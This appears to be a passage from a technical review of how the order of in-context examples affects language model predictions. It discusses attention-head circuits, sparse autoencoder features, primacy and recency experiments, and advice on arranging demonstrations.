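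Gao and Gao also made that comparison, and they attributed the changes on single prompts to the readers, which attend more to late label tokens. The readers' scores rose by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, so, other things being equal, the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. A single reader's score is typically only 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher for the matching class, so for many readers a late label of the wrong class can get more attention than an early label of the right one.

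Yu and Ananiadou had already traced recency bias to attention scores in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024). In Llama-7B and GPT-J, they found twelve heads especially important for classification with the labels "foo" and "bar", six for each label. Disabling the six that supported the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. As in Gao and Gao's circuit, the values at the label tokens contained the labels, and the match between query and key determined how much of each label the heads copied.

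Yu and Ananiadou tested how position affected this match by moving two demonstrations of the correct label from the end of the prompt to the start. The heads then attended to them less. Removing the contribution of position from the scores lowered attention to nearby labels and raised it for distant ones. This reduced the standard deviation of attention across different orders by about 40% in both models, but accuracy still varied a good deal. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining sensitivity to earlier layers, where the final token may already hold more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones.

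Their prompts weaken the evidence about how these heads find the right answer. In the prompts they used to identify the heads, the last two demonstrations always had the correct label, so a model that repeated the latest label would have scored 100%. Some of the twelve heads may therefore copy recent labels regardless of the query. Gao and Gao's prompts mix the order of the classes, and their sentence swaps test the matching directly.

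In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested models on arithmetic rather than sentence classification. The models had to infer an operation from several worked examples, one of which was wrong. How much the wrong example hurt performance depended on its position, although every example gave equally good evidence. In two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, they looked for attention heads that attended heavily to one position and whose output changed a lot when the example there was wrong. Removing these heads made the harm moderately more even across positions. This supports the idea that attention heads cause some of the order sensitivity, but the measure of unevenness does not distinguish a preference for early examples from a preference for late ones.

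### Heads that push against the latest label

Gao and Gao found 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 of Qwen that counteract the readers' bias toward late labels. They call these heads brakes because the heads lower the probability of the most recent label. When they removed the brakes, the model was biased toward whichever label came last. The brakes therefore make a correction inside the model somewhat like the one Zhao and colleagues' calibration makes to its output.

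With twelve demonstrations, the brakes roughly offset the readers' bias toward the end of the list. With six, Gao and Gao report that the brakes produced a net effect against the latest label. In a behavioural test, that effect could look like primacy bias despite the readers' opposite bias.

A small example shows how these opposing effects combine. Suppose a prompt has two "foo" and two "bar" demonstrations and a query whose correct answer is "bar". The readers' score for a label token is 0.3 nats higher if its sentence matches the query, and rises by 0.2 nats with each place in the list. If the order is bar, bar, foo, foo, the scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Without the sink, softmax gives the "bar" tokens 47.5% of the attention and the "foo" tokens 52.5%, so the later labels get more attention even though their sentences don't match the query.

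Suppose also that each percentage point of difference in attention adds 0.1 nats to the margin, and that the brakes push by 1 nat against whichever label came last. The six possible label patterns then give these margins:

| Order of the labels | Attention to "bar" | Margin from readers alone | Margin with brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| foo, foo, bar, bar | 66.8% | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| foo, bar, foo, bar | 62.2% | +2.4 | +1.4 |
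| bar, foo, foo, bar | 58.4% | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| foo, bar, bar, foo | 56.5% | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| bar, foo, bar, foo | 52.5% | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| bar, bar, foo, foo | 47.5% | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Without the brakes, the average margin is 2.5 nats when the correct label comes last and 0.4 when the other label does. With the brakes, the averages are 1.5 and 1.4, so the last label no longer has much of an advantage. The margin still ranges from 0.5 to 2.4 nats, because reducing the last label's advantage does not cancel the effect of how the first three are arranged. A similar effect may explain why Gao and Gao found large changes on single prompts even though the brakes removed the general preference for late labels.

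The example does not match their results in one respect. Its average margin over the six patterns is about 1.5 nats with or without the brakes, because the correct label comes last in half of the patterns. In Qwen, removing the 24 brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Unless the last label was wrong much more than half the time in their prompts, the real brakes must also suppress the correct label when it isn't the latest, so offsetting recency can be only part of what they do.

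Earlier work on similar heads suggests what the rest might be. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of a word when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which raises that of "war". If the brakes in Qwen work the same way, they would suppress whichever label the readers are copying most strongly. That label would often be the correct one and often the latest one, which could explain both effects.

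### Where the brakes come from

McDougall and colleagues found that suppressing copies improved GPT-2's predictions overall, but they did not know why training produces heads that suppress copies. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced the order in which copying and suppression develop in *Copying Before Suppression*. They tested Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, on unfinished sentences that name one person twice and another once. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence ends at "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

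Early in training, the models chose the repeated name more often than the correct one. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell as low as 31.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. At that point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name, but the head that later did most to suppress it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention. As that head developed, the model's accuracy recovered. Suppression of recent labels could similarly develop after the heads that copy labels, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test demonstrations or their order.

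Gao and Gao tried to strengthen the brakes by further training. They expected a preference for late labels to cost more accuracy in prompts with many demonstrations, so they predicted that training on such prompts would make the brakes stronger. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on prompts with many demonstrations and another on prompts with few, for 400 steps each, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They then removed the same 24 brakes from both:

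| Model | Rise in margin after removing the brakes, in nats |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | +1.39 |
| Fine-tuned on few demonstrations | +1.44 |
| Fine-tuned on many demonstrations | +1.32 |

The prediction failed. The readers changed instead, and removing them cost about three times as much after either kind of training.

Long prompts may still encourage brakes to form during the original training, which is much longer than 400 steps. The 95% intervals on the last two figures extend about half a nat in each direction, so the test could have missed a moderate change. Because Gao and Gao removed the same 24 heads as before, they also would not have noticed if fine-tuning had turned other heads into brakes.

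### How far the circuit extends

Gao and Gao limit their account to short sentences, mostly with two classes and single-token labels, and to prompts with at most twelve demonstrations. They do not cover instructions, long answers or choices among many classes. The heads that fill each role differ between models. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the effect of order. In Llama, no single head changes the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing 24 brake heads together raises it by 1.90 nats.

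Follow-up tests found readers, brakes and a gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The heads identified in the 4-billion-parameter base model still accounted for most of the effect in its instruction-tuned version. These tests measured the effects of removing heads or changing the gate but did not repeat the analysis of order, so it is unclear whether the brakes offset recency equally well at every size.

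The circuit also contains more heads than Gao and Gao first identified. In one test on Qwen, they kept only selected heads active at the final arrow and replaced the output of all the others. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. When they kept 110 more, the margin was higher than in the complete model, because many of the heads still replaced were also brakes. The 24 brakes in the order experiments are therefore not the only ones, and Gao and Gao did not measure how the others respond to order.

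With meaningful labels, much of the answer comes from outside the circuit. Gao and Gao compared prompts that used a concept's own words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", with prompts that swapped them. In all three models, about half of the margin came from the demonstrations and half from the meaning of the words. Qwen's margin was also much larger than with arbitrary labels on the same tasks, 5.4 nats compared with about 1.6. The original film prompt uses "positive" and "negative", so a model could probably answer it partly from what those words mean. With arbitrary labels, reordering often moved the margin by a nat or so, and a shift of that size in the film prompt would usually leave the answer the same.

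## Whether the first or the last item prevails when items conflict

When every item in a prompt supports the same answer, the answer can't show which item mattered most. Salvatore and colleagues' free-recall task has a similar limitation, because a model can output the first noun without rejecting the last. When two items support different answers, the model has to give one more weight.

Two of the studies below use conflicting demonstrations. The other two use short documents that disagree and long lists of updates, so their results apply to demonstrations only by analogy.

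### Features reserved for the first demonstration

Cho and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Understanding Primacy Effects in Large Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for the cause of primacy in the vectors that a model computes for the demonstrations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites one of these vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The version that *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes has two steps:

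f = JumpReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here *h* is the model's vector. The first step gives every feature a score and sets the score to zero unless it exceeds the feature's threshold. Suppose the thresholds are all 1 and four features score 3.0, 0.4, −2.0 and 1.5. Only the first and fourth keep nonzero scores, so the second step rebuilds the vector as 3.0 times the first direction plus 1.5 times the fourth, plus a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild vectors accurately with few active features, then work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. They fit the autoencoder after the language model is trained so, unlike attention heads, the features are a description of the model's vectors and not components of the model.

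Cho and Hockenmaier had already used these tools to improve in-context learning in *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning* (2025). In the 2026 paper they propose that a model reserves a particular set of features for the meaning of the first demonstration, and that these features affect how it processes everything after it. They call this set the Dedicated Primacy Subspace. In few-shot classification, they found two kinds of feature in it:

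- Affirmative features encode support for the first demonstration's label.
- Contrastive features become active when later input contradicts that label, and they emphasise the alternatives.

In the film prompt, the first label is "positive". Affirmative features would support that label, and contrastive ones would become active at "The plot drags from the first scene". If a shuffle put that review first, features reserved for the first demonstration should now support "negative". An ordinary sentiment feature would keep its meaning in any order, so shuffling can distinguish the two kinds of feature.

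The two kinds of feature can have opposite effects on the answer. The first demonstration might therefore affect how a model processes the others even if the model doesn't output that demonstration's label. This makes the hypothesis compatible with a wider range of behaviour than simple primacy is, but also harder to refute by counting answers.

Cho and Hockenmaier intervened on the features and report that a subset had causal effects in the direction of primacy. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) illustrates a way to intervene on features in in-context tasks generally. The method encodes the model's vector, sets the chosen features to zero, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen features change. Removing nine features at the end of the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing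 nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. That experiment did not concern primacy, but it shows that an in-context task can depend heavily on a few features.

Interventions are important here because a feature can accompany a bias without causing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders tend to pick out simple cues that occur alongside a complex behaviour, such as the word "wait" in written reasoning. The first demonstration has a simple cue of its own, since no other demonstration comes before it. Xiang and colleagues found that vectors from the first position in Llama-2-7B differed most from the rest. A feature could therefore mark the start of the list even if the model gave the first label no extra weight. This makes the features that had causal effects much better evidence for the hypothesis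 than the others.

### One wrong demonstration among several

Jiao and colleagues set up a sharper conflict with an arithmetic test in which one demonstration is wrong. A question mark replaces the operator, so a prompt might contain 4 ? 3 = 7, 6 ? 2 = 8, 9 ? 5 = 4 and 2 ? 7 = 9, and then ask for 8 ? 3. Three of the four examples fit addition, so the best answer is 11, but a model that follows the third example will answer 5. In a second task, models learned invented names for colours and objects, and one example gave the wrong colour.

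One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case, although the prompts told the models to think step by step. The harm persisted when seven of eight examples were right. In the arithmetic task, when the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B used that example's operation 81% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 71%. A model choosing at random between the task's two wrong operations would still use the example's operation half the time.

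Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors in each layer of the models and could detect both the right and the wrong operation from the early and middle layers on. The models began to favour particular answers only in late layers. In one readout, from prompts with one wrong example among four, the final layer gave the right operation a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. The wrong operation thus had 36% of their combined probability, though only a quarter of the examples supported it.

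Jiao and colleagues do not identify the first or the last position as generally the most damaging. They measure unevenness as the variance of the accuracy loss across positions, which would be 75 whether the losses were 30, 10, 10 and 10 points or 10, 10, 10 and 30. Some of the variance they found must be noise. With four demonstrations, the arithmetic task had 180 comparisons per position, so a loss of 16 points has a standard error of nearly 3.

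Removing five to ten of the heads that Jiao and colleagues held responsible reduced the variance by only 12% to 23%. Removing such heads also improved accuracy on the corrupted prompts, by up to 11% in relative terms in Llama-3.2-3B but by no more than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

### Two documents that disagree

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) measured the direction of the bias using documents instead of demonstrations. The test gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short texts, an older official guideline and a newer team update. Each recommended a different word, such as "Agile" or "Waterfall", and the model had to choose between the two words.

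Three things could affect the choice: the model's liking for one of the words, the source of each recommendation, and the order of the texts. Fitch separated them by running each pair of words in four versions. In each version, *e* is the log-probability of "Waterfall" minus that of "Agile", in nats. Suppose the model produces these values:

| Version | First text | Second text | e |
|---|---|---|---|
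| 1 | guideline: Agile | update: Waterfall | +1.1 |
| 2 | update: Waterfall | guideline: Agile | +1.7 |
| 3 | guideline: Waterfall | update: Agile | −0.3 |
| 4 | update: Agile | guideline: Waterfall | −0.9 |

Adding and subtracting the four values isolates each influence:

- word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4 = +0.4
- source = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4 = +1.0
- position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4 = −0.3

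"Waterfall" comes second in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3, so a negative position score means the model favours whichever word comes first. The source score is positive because "Waterfall" does better as the update. The remaining combination, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 4, should be close to zero if nothing else interferes, and here it is exactly zero.

Versions 1 and 2 alone would overstate the preference for the update. Their average is +1.4, but 0.4 of that comes from a bias toward the word "Waterfall". In an early trial without the full design, Fitch found that word preferences created a false effect of 1.58 nats.

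Fitch used 13 pairs of project-management words and ten sets of wordings. The texts had neutral headings such as "Document A" or headings that named their source. Their sentences were identical except for the recommended word, differed in structure, or carried the source in the sentence itself. Some versions also contained a short phrase right before the answer, such as "is Agile", which might prompt the model to copy. Primacy appeared in all ten conditions, with these average strengths in nats:

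| Headings | Sentences | With the copying phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Different | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Source named | Identical | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Source named | Different | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Source named | Also name the source | 0.21 | 0.27 |

On average, a word with no other advantage would win from first place 54% of the time at a strength of 0.17 and 71% of the time at 0.88. In five conditions, one to three of the 13 pairs showed the opposite effect. The advantage of first place is therefore fairly reliable for this model, but its size depends on the wording.

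A simple copying mechanism is unlikely to cause primacy. If the model favoured the first text because the repeated phrase led it back there, removing the phrase should weaken primacy, but with neutral headings and identical sentences, removing it nearly doubled the effect. Fitch suggests that repeating the whole sentence, rather than the phrase, strengthens primacy. The evidence for that is weaker because identical sentences can be assigned to the sources in only one way, while different sentences can be assigned in two. Fitch averaged over both, which could itself have lowered the figures for different sentences.

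The source mattered more than position. When both the heading and the sentence named the source and the copying phrase was absent, the source effect was about four times the position effect (1.05 nats against 0.27). On average, the model favoured the team update over the official guideline in either position. Adding the copying phrase halved the source effect and reduced the ratio to about 2.5, so the ratio also depends on the template. In these conditions, the model favoured text described as new but also text placed early in the prompt, so recency in content and recency in position can have opposite effects.

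### First and latest values of the same item

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on lists in which later lines replace earlier ones. For example, a list might give "visual art: impressionism" and, many lines later, "visual art: baroque". Each list had 46 categories with 3 to 300 values each, for a total of 138 to 13,800 lines. They then asked the models for either the first or the latest value of a category.

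With three values per category, the models found the first and latest values equally well, about 94% of the time. With 300, they found the first value 25% of the time and the latest only 3%. Every model scored better overall on first values than on latest ones. In comparable experiments with people, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than the reverse.

Chattaraj and Raj call this a primacy bias of transformer attention and attribute it to the causal mask, though they did not examine any model's internals. The design of the experiment could explain part of it more simply. Each list opens with one value for every category, followed by shuffled updates, so all the first values are in the first 46 lines, where no category repeats. The latest values are scattered among older ones, typically within the last couple of hundred lines, and to identify a value as the latest, a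 model has to rule out another one further down. The first value is therefore easier to find even without a positional bias.

The wrong answers also fit a search problem better than a bias toward the start, at least in long lists. Chattaraj and Raj numbered positions from 0 for a category's first value to 1 for its latest. When models failed to give the latest of three values, the average position of their wrong answers was 0.12. Choosing evenly between the other two would average 0.25, so the models favored the first. But as the lists grew, the average moved toward the midpoint, as it would if models were choosing at random among the earlier values rather than favoring the first.

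With 200 or more values, a model's score for latest values also varied between lists, from above 85% on some to below 5% on others. Each list covers all 46 categories, so the model mostly got them right or wrong together. A steady bias in favour of early tokens would instead produce middling scores. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on either early or late positions, but the model may instead have interpreted the request one way for the whole list.

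Some individual scores look unreliable. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones. If the curve is made of straight lines between the tested list lengths, a model that is always right with three values per category and never right with ten or more would score 22.0. It would be strange for a model that can find the first of 300 values to fail completely on the latest of ten. Incomplete replies could be part of the cause, since the models returned no value in 42.5% of all errors on latest values. GPT-5's score of 186.4 for first values is also about 4 points higher than is possible with its reported 38% accuracy at 300 values.

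In the paper's tests, larger models were better at recalling first values but not latest ones. This finding depends on rough guesses at the size of commercial models. The paper lists GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, though the three are certainly not the same size.

### Why the results point both ways

The studies that found a preference for one end differ in almost every other respect. Of the studies in the table, Zhao and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments found the clearest preference for late labels.

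| Study | Conflicting items | Number | What it measured | Which end prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | labels of demonstrations | 4 | how often the model gave each label | last |
| Cho and Hockenmaier | labels of demonstrations | a few | internal features | first |
| Gao and Gao | labels of demonstrations | 6 or 12 | log-probability of the labels | against the last with 6, neither with 12 |
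| Fitch | documents | 2 | log-probability of the answers | first |
| Chattaraj and Raj | values of a category | 3 to 300 | accuracy on the value requested | neither with 3, first with 300 |

The tests measure different things. Chattaraj and Raj tell the model which value to return, so an error means it failed to find that value. Fitch lets the model choose, so its answer shows a preference. In the film prompt, the model isn't told to choose between demonstrations, and the right answer depends on the query. Preference and retrieval may therefore favour different ends of the list. A model could be poor at finding the latest of 300 values and still be influenced by the last of four labels when it judges a new review.

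The number of items can change whether the first or the last prevails, even if the model's biases stay the same. Suppose each item's weight is 1 plus 0.2 for every item before it, and the first item gets a bonus of 0.5. With two items, the first has a weight of 1.5 and the last 1.2, so the first prevails. With four, the last has a weight of 1.6 and prevails. Some evidence fits this pattern, including Gao and Gao's results with six and twelve demonstrations and the shift toward late words that Bajaj and colleagues found in Gemma. Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite, but longer lists also made the latest value harder to find.

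A conflict between only two answers also can't show whether a model favours the first or suppresses the last, because lowering the probability of one answer raises the other's. Gao and Gao found heads in Qwen3-4B that suppress the most recent label. Similar heads in Gemma would produce Fitch's result without the model treating the first text specially. A test using three documents with three different answers could separate the two explanations. Favouring the first document should make its answer more probable than the second's, while suppressing the last should raise the first two answers about equally.

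Wording changed the strength of primacy fivefold in Fitch's experiment, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-3 behaved differently. Fitch found the strongest primacy when the texts shared a template. Demonstrations nearly always share one too, yet GPT-3 favoured the last label in such prompts. The position of the answer may matter more, because each label in a few-shot prompt comes at the end of its demonstration, and the last label comes right before the query.

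The two studies also tested different models. Zhao and colleagues mostly used a 2020 GPT-3 model that was not trained to follow instructions, while Chattaraj and Raj mostly used chat models from 2023 to 2025. Even among these later models, the gap between scores for first and latest values on identical lists ranged from 8 points for Claude 4.5 Opus to 164 for o1. All seven Claude models had gaps below 40, compared with an average of about 70. If the causal mask gives first values an advantage in all these models, training or some other part of the design can remove most of it.

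## Rules for ordering examples, tested against what the accounts predict

The accounts in the earlier sections describe how much influence different positions in the prompt have. To turn them into advice on ordering examples, we also need to decide which example should have the most influence. The usual choice is the one most similar to the query, because its answer or method is most likely to apply.

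### What each account predicts

| Account | Best place for the most useful example | What its proofs or measurements support | What the advice also assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | First, unless other text takes the first places | Early tokens gain influence as layers are added | Influence improves accuracy |
| Residual connections | Last | The final token keeps extra influence, but it belongs to the query | The extra influence spreads back to the last example |
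| Position encodings that favour nearby text | Last | Influence shifts toward the end | The shift outweighs the effect of the mask |
| Label-token circuit | No fixed place | In Qwen3-4B, little average preference with twelve examples, a push against the last label with six, and large shifts on single prompts | Other models and tasks have a similar balance of heads |
| Training demands | Depends on the training data | Small models trained on lists developed different biases for different recall tasks | Someone knows what ordinary training text demands |
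| Associative memory (2023) | None for a trained model | Early positions are learned faster with absolute position encodings | The difference survives full training and matters in short prompts |

None of these accounts gives a rule about accuracy without an added assumption. The result for the causal mask is the closest to a strict prediction, but it concerns influence rather than accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues have a short proof that, under their assumption about attention, another layer can't reduce the share of the final token's vector that comes from any opening stretch of the prompt. Every earlier token's vector contains at least as large a share of that stretch, and the new layer replaces the final token's vector with a weighted average of itself and the earlier vectors.

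The exception for prompts that begin with other text is also uncertain. Chowdhury proposes that any stretch of text between clear boundaries, such as separators, has its own U-shaped profile. If a block of demonstrations is such a stretch, its first example would keep an advantage even after long instructions. The evidence is thin, since it comes from spikes in influence where documents join, in one model with half a billion parameters.

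### Six examples and two labels

Suppose the film prompt has six demonstrations, listed here from most to least similar to the query, "Lovely songs, but the story drags":

- A: "The plot drags from the first scene" (negative)
- B: "Lovely songs from start to finish" (positive)
- C: "The story makes no sense" (negative)
- D: "A warm and funny film" (positive)
- E: "Wooden acting and a dull script" (negative)
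- F: "I would happily watch it again" (positive)

The right answer is "negative". A has a relevance of 3, B has 2 and the others have 1 each. Each review contributes its relevance times a weight for its position. The push toward "negative" is the total for the negative reviews minus the total for the positive ones. The weights, from first position to last, are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for a primacy bias, the reverse for a recency bias, and 3, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for a U-shaped bias.

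| Order | Reason for choosing it | Push under primacy | Push under recency | Push under a U shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F | Causal mask | +10 | −3 | +4 |
| F E D C B A | Encodings that favour nearby text | −3 | +10 | +4 |
| F E D C A B | Label-token circuit | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| D C A B F E | Protection against either bias | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| A C E B D F | Labels grouped | +18 | −11 | +5 |

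On the label-token circuit account, a writer who trusts A's label should put A near the end but follow it with a review that has the other label, because Gao and Gao found a push against the last label with six demonstrations. The table leaves out this push, which would make "negative" more likely in that order. The training-demands account gives no order until someone establishes what the model's training required, and the 2023 paper gives none.

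A wrong guess about the bias can reverse the answer. The pushes under primacy and recency add up to 7 in every row, so any gain under one bias is an equal loss under the other. Grouping the examples by label is the riskiest choice. The order D C A B F E gets the right answer under all three biases, but only by small margins. A prompt writer can avoid guessing by testing orders on labelled development data or, without labels, scoring them by entropy.

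### Putting the most similar example first or last

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) compared placing the most similar example first and last in the prompt for factual questions. For each question in the Natural Questions dataset, the researchers used the 64 most similar training questions as demonstrations. GPT-3 answered 42.8% correctly with the most similar example last, 41.6% with it first, and 42.0% to 42.5% in three random orders.

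A recency bias predicts this ranking, but the differences are small. With about 3,600 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. On two other datasets, WebQuestions and TriviaQA, putting the most similar example first worked slightly better. Choosing similar examples mattered far more than ordering them. With 64 random examples, the score on Natural Questions was only 28.6%.

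Newer models show even less difference. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B in experiments on 18 datasets. Its comparison of orders gave these average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task | Random order | Most similar first | Most similar last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 31.0 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
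| Translation | 55.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning | 65.0 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| Classification | 53.9 | 53.4 | 53.9 |

The paper concludes that order does not affect performance, but these averages support only the narrower claim that neither end is generally a better place for the most similar example. Reordering the examples could change many answers without changing the average if it corrected about as many as it made wrong. The label-token circuit account predicts something like this, whereas a strong primacy or recency bias should have made the averages in the last two columns differ.

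In the same paper, arranging examples from easiest to hardest significantly beat random selection in 3 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, where one or two would be expected by chance.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, retrieved relevant examples for each query and compared ordering them by relevance with three random shuffles. They found no significant difference on any of their six datasets.

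Similarity may also be the wrong criterion for reasoning tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* used demonstrations with worked solutions, and on geometry, number theory and detective-story questions, the examples most similar to the query gave worse results than the least similar ones. One query needed the altitude to the longest side of a right-angled triangle. The retrieved example was also about right-angled triangles, but its solution used the fixed side ratio of a triangle with a 60-degree angle. Putting that example in the most influential position would make the wrong method more prominent.

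Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, use demonstrations from one domain to help with another, such as maths problems for logic puzzles. By default they put the most similar example first, and they include the reverse order as a check. They also compared measuring similarity by shared words with measuring it by the closeness of vectors that represent meaning, and overall accuracy was nearly identical, at 66.7% and 66.6%. If such different measures work equally well, the top example in either ranking may not be much more useful than the next few.

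### Grouping the labels or mixing them

Both primacy and recency predict that grouping examples by label will hurt performance, because one label then fills the favoured end of the prompt. We can tell which end is favoured by checking which label the model predicts too often.

Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, tested the effect of putting all the examples with one label at the start or end of the list. They used texts from Twitter and search engines, some of which advertised illicit goods or services. With 32 or more examples, accuracy was noticeably lower than with mixed labels. The model wrongly flagged more harmless texts when the illicit examples were nearest the query, and fewer when the harmless examples were nearest, though it then risked missing illicit texts.

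This is recency bias, which Zhao and colleagues also found in GPT-3. It counts against a general primacy bias from the causal mask, though position encodings or the training data could have outweighed the mask's effect. It also differs from the push against the last label that Gao and Gao found with six demonstrations. Their circuit might not apply to this model and these longer texts, or the push might be too weak to offset a long run of identical labels.

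The harm from grouping can be much greater when there are many labels. Bertsch and colleagues sorted demonstrations by label on Clinic-150, a dataset of user requests with 151 categories. With 1,169 demonstrations, sorting lowered the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by 25.7 percentage points. With few demonstrations, sorting made little difference, as expected, because most labels appeared at most once.

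Bertsch and colleagues suggest that an example's vectors are more useful when they contain information from nearby examples with other labels. Sorting by label removes most of this contrast, since most of an example's neighbours then share its label. A positional bias would also explain the drop, because most of the 151 labels would be far from the favoured end of the prompt. The two explanations predict different errors. Under a positional bias, wrong answers should cluster on the labels at one end, while a loss of contrast should mostly make the model confuse similar categories.

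### Adding more examples

Adding examples often improves accuracy far more than rearranging them. When Bertsch and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 1,000, the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window rose by an average of 36.8 points on five classification datasets.

The benefit of adding demonstrations depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that with two labels, most of their models stopped improving after 16 to 32 demonstrations, but with 13 labels they were still improving at 128. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, performance levelled off and then declined as the prompt approached the length limit.

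More examples also tend to make random reordering less important. Across all their datasets, Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. Wu and colleagues shuffled fixed sets of demonstrations for Mistral-7B and measured the standard deviation of its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In points out of 100, it was:

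| Number of demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 3.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Thirteen labels | about 1.8 | about 1.8 | about 1.8 | 1.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that with a moderate or large number of demonstrations, a system can safely ignore their order. Their test of grouped labels shows that this holds only for random orders. With 16 demonstrations of each label, a random shuffle has about a one in 300 million chance of separating the labels completely, but someone who copies demonstrations from a file sorted by label will get that order.

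A fixed positional bias can explain why shuffling matters less as examples are added. Suppose two labels are equally common and the weights rise steadily from 1 for the first place to *k* for the last. The gap between the labels' shares of the total weight is then

- k / (2(k + 1)) when the labels are grouped
- typically about 1 / √(3(k + 1)) when the order is random (its standard deviation)

The second gap shrinks as *k* grows because each label gets a more even mixture of strong and weak places. The first stays close to one half. An alternative is a bias that fades with distance, in which each demonstration has 5% less weight than the one after it. The two kinds of bias give different results:

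| Number of demonstrations | Steady bias, grouped | Steady bias, shuffled | Fading bias, grouped | Fading bias, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44% | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 64 | 49% | 7% | 68% | 11% |

Wu and colleagues found that, with two labels, shuffling mattered less as examples were added. The steady bias fits this result, but it doesn't explain why grouping examples by those labels became noticeably harmful only from 32 examples. The fading bias explains the grouping result, but it predicts that shuffling should matter more as examples are added. Neither bias fits both results, so the number of examples probably also changes how the model uses them.

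*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found that the standard deviation of the loss across example orders was about 11% of the average loss in text classification and linear regression. The paper treats this variation as small enough to ignore, but predicts that order will matter more when the examples contain worked mathematical reasoning.

### Worked solutions and reasoning models

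The evidence that adding worked solutions increases order sensitivity, as *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports, is mixed. In a repeat of the test with new examples, the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders was as follows, in percentage points:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 (90 for geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
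| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and a standard deviation computed from only five orders is uncertain by about a third. It is safer to conclude that adding worked solutions does not reliably reduce the effect of order.

Llama's results depended heavily on who wrote the solutions. When the demonstrations contained Llama's own solutions, all with wrong final answers, the standard deviation with 32 examples fell from 8.1 points to 1.1, and average accuracy rose from 22% to 36%. The positions were the same in both cases, so a fixed preference for certain positions can't fully explain the sensitivity to order. Solutions in its own style may be easier for Llama to follow in any order.

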